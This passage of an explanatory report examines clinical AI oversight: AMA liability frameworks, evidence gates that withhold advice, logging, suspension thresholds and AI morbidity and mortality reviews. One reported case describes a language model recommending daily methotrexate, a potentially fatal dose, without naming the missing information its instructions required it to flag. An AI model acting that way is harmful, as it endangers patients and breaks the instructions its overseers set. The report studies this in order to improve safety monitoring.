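American hospitals also answer to the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them. In September 2025, it published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance's seven parts cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

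The voluntary guidance's parts on monitoring and reporting matter most for a gate, because they also apply to tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. But each hospital still has to decide for itself what to count and when to switch a tool off. Hospitals would have a much stronger reason to follow the guidance if their accreditation depended on it.

### What the AMA proposes

The AMA published two frameworks in October 2026. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) covers the first, on AI that carries out tasks by itself. Under this framework, as in the staged release of the Utah pilots, a system gets more freedom as its record grows. Anyone applying this principle has to say how much evidence is enough. A short, error-free record might be enough for acne cream but not for blood thinners.

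Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the second framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the parts of a contract that determine who pays if a patient sues. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, gives the reasoning, which is that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of how others develop and deploy it.

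In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible for harmful errors if it makes a physician use a particular product.

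The AMA represents physicians, so its position is not neutral. Physicians, hospitals and device makers would each like someone else to do more of the checking. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, and the device makers' association wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Advice wrongly withheld

The liability argument is easier to follow when an AI gives bad advice and a patient is harmed than when a gate withholds good advice. Suppose the chest pain adviser makes no recommendation, the family doctor sends the man home, and he has a heart attack that night. A sensible principle, though not a statement of any state's law, is that whoever could most easily have prevented the harm should be responsible for it.

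| Why no advice appeared | Who could most easily have prevented the harm |
|---|---|
| The gate had crashed but reported "insufficient evidence" | Developer |
| The hospital had set a much stricter threshold than the developer tested | Hospital |
| The system deferred the case, and nobody was on duty to take it | Hospital |
| The gate correctly reported that troponin was missing | Doctor |

In the last row, the doctor may have taken the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing was urgent. The FDA also counts it as automation bias when people fail to act because a system didn't prompt them. If the developer had advertised the system for catching emergencies, the developer should share the responsibility.

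The man's lawyer would also have to show that the advice would have made a difference. That is difficult if the log contains only what the system released. Even with a complete log, the lawyer would still have to show that the doctor would have followed the advice, which clinicians in the Kenyan trial did not always do.

Evidence gates may also change who is liable in one of the AMA's own examples, in which an AI gives a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results and the physician may be unable to verify it. There is a good case for blaming the developer if the system hides the gap. A gate that displays "troponin missing" helps protect the patient, but it may leave the physician with more of the liability, because the physician can no longer say that the gap was invisible.

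### A hurried approval

A confirmation step can protect a developer from liability even if it does little for patients. If a clinician has one hour to approve 60 AI-drafted prescriptions and signs one with a dangerous dose, the developer can argue that a professional made the final decision. Bettelheim reports that this argument worked in an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

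Responsibility for a missed error should depend on whether the clinician had a realistic chance to catch it. A clinician with one minute per prescription, including the time to open the record, probably did not, and the hospital that set the schedule should bear much of the responsibility. If the clinician had ten minutes and signed after five seconds, the fault is mostly the clinician's. Time stamps would help tell these cases apart.

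Complete protection for physicians would remove one reason to read before signing. The AMA's condition that physicians use the product as intended partly answers this objection. If the instructions tell the clinician to check kidney function and the dose, a clinician who signs after five seconds isn't using the product as intended. But developers write the instructions, and they could list so many checks that no busy doctor would qualify for protection.

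Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care, which courts use to judge whether a doctor acted reasonably, may come to include AI. A doctor could then be sued for ignoring a correct AI recommendation as well as for following a wrong one. A short recorded reason for the doctor's decision would be useful evidence in either case.

### Oversight after launch

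*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This warning is widely applicable, although the evidence behind it is shaky.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live goes too far, because a hospital may monitor a system without describing the monitoring in a paper, and a study that ends soon after launch has little to report. His article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how its studies were chosen. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none that reported continued oversight would be compatible with up to 22% of all such studies reporting it. Some projects do have continued oversight,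 such as Included Health's pilot with its daily reviews.

### What to record

A hospital can use a log of released advice to measure how often that advice was wrong. To find out whether the gate is too strict, it also needs to record each case in which advice was withheld, the reason, and any recommendation the system produced but did not show.

Suppose a gate withholds 200 recommendations, and the final diagnoses show that 110 of them were right. Releasing all 200 would also have released 90 errors, so the total doesn't show that the gate was too strict. The cases just below the threshold are more informative. If 39 of the 40 closest to it were right, the threshold may be stricter than necessary. Forty cases are too few to certify a lower threshold, but that result would justify collecting more.

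The antibiotic system by Gárate and colleagues produces no hidden recommendation when inputs are missing. Staff can add the missing inputs later and rerun the case.

The hospital should also track how long deferred patients waited, what the clinician decided and how the patients fared.

A low override rate is hard to interpret. If clinicians reject only 1% of recommendations, the system may be excellent, or they may be accepting them unread. To find out which, a second clinician can review a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations without seeing the first clinician's choice. The sample has to include accepted cases that seemed to go well, because otherwise the hospital learns the true diagnosis mainly for patients who came back.

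### When to test again and when to stop

A new version of the language model, a changed setting or a different group of patients can make earlier results irrelevant. After a software change, the hospital can run a fixed set of old cases through both versions and compare which cases each version releases. This quickly shows whether the gate's behavior has changed, but only recent local cases can show whether it still meets its target. The hospital needs to know about a change to test it, so the contract should require the vendor to announce every update.

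Between tests, a hospital needs a rule for responding to errors. Suppose it certified a gate at 95% accuracy, so up to 5% of released recommendations may be wrong, and checks a random sample of them every month. The table shows how two possible rules would perform.

| Cases checked per month | Suspend at | Chance of a false alarm in a month (error rate still 5%) | Chance of an alarm in a month if the error rate doubles to 10% |
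|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 errors | 1.6% | 13% |
| 100 | 10 errors | 2.8% | 55% |

If reviewers checked 20 cases a month, they would take between seven and eight months on average to notice that the error rate had doubled. If they checked 100, they would take just under two months, with a false alarm about every three years. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error.

Some events, such as a death that may be linked to the system's advice or an unannounced change of model, are good reasons to stop releasing recommendations at once rather than wait for a monthly count. But suspension suddenly leaves clinicians to handle every case, so a hospital can often take a smaller step first, such as requiring approval for each recommendation. It should keep fixed emergency warnings running throughout.

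### Reviewing a single failure

Monthly figures don't explain why something went wrong. Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss a death or complication to learn from it without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. A clinician reports what the system received, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators add details such as the model version and the logs. The review group then classifies the event in four steps and names someone to carry out the correction by a set date.

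One of their five cases concerns a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Patients with this disease take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. Her old records give the dose, 10 mg, but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle has "daily" on it. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended renewing 10 mg daily with routine monitoring, which would give her seven times the weekly amount.

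| Step | Classification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The records were incomplete, and the pill bottle gave the wrong frequency |
| Mechanism | The model trusted the bottle and didn't recognise a well-known danger |
| Clinical pathway | The doctor received a recommendation that could cause severe poisoning |
| Corrective action | A fixed rule that checks methotrexate frequency, a comparison of medication records, a warning when outside records are incomplete, pharmacist review and monitoring of similar renewals |

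All three conditions are relevant to this case. The evidence was insufficient because the only source for the frequency was unreliable. The risk was high because of the drug. Confirmation would have helped only if the doctor knew the correct schedule or stopped to look it up. The model's instructions required it to name any missing information that its recommendation depended on, and it didn't. The fixed rule is the most convincing correction because it doesn't depend on the model or on an attentive doctor.

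The form lists the case's source as "clinician report", but Mui and colleagues produced this case and the other four by giving written scenarios to language models, and no patient was involved. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. People who hadn't designed the categories would probably agree less often. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

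They do address who has the power to act, which many monitoring plans neglect. The review group should be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, be able to assign corrections to any department, and have a defined threshold for alerting management or regulators. Legal protection for patient safety work can keep the group's discussions confidential, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes. It doesn't normally cover the patient's original medical record, so an injured patient can still obtain that.

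The framework relies mostly on people noticing that AI played a part in an error. They are least likely to notice when a gate withheld good advice, because nothing appeared on the screen. A hospital can find some of these cases by reviewing a few random entries from its log of withheld recommendations in the same way.
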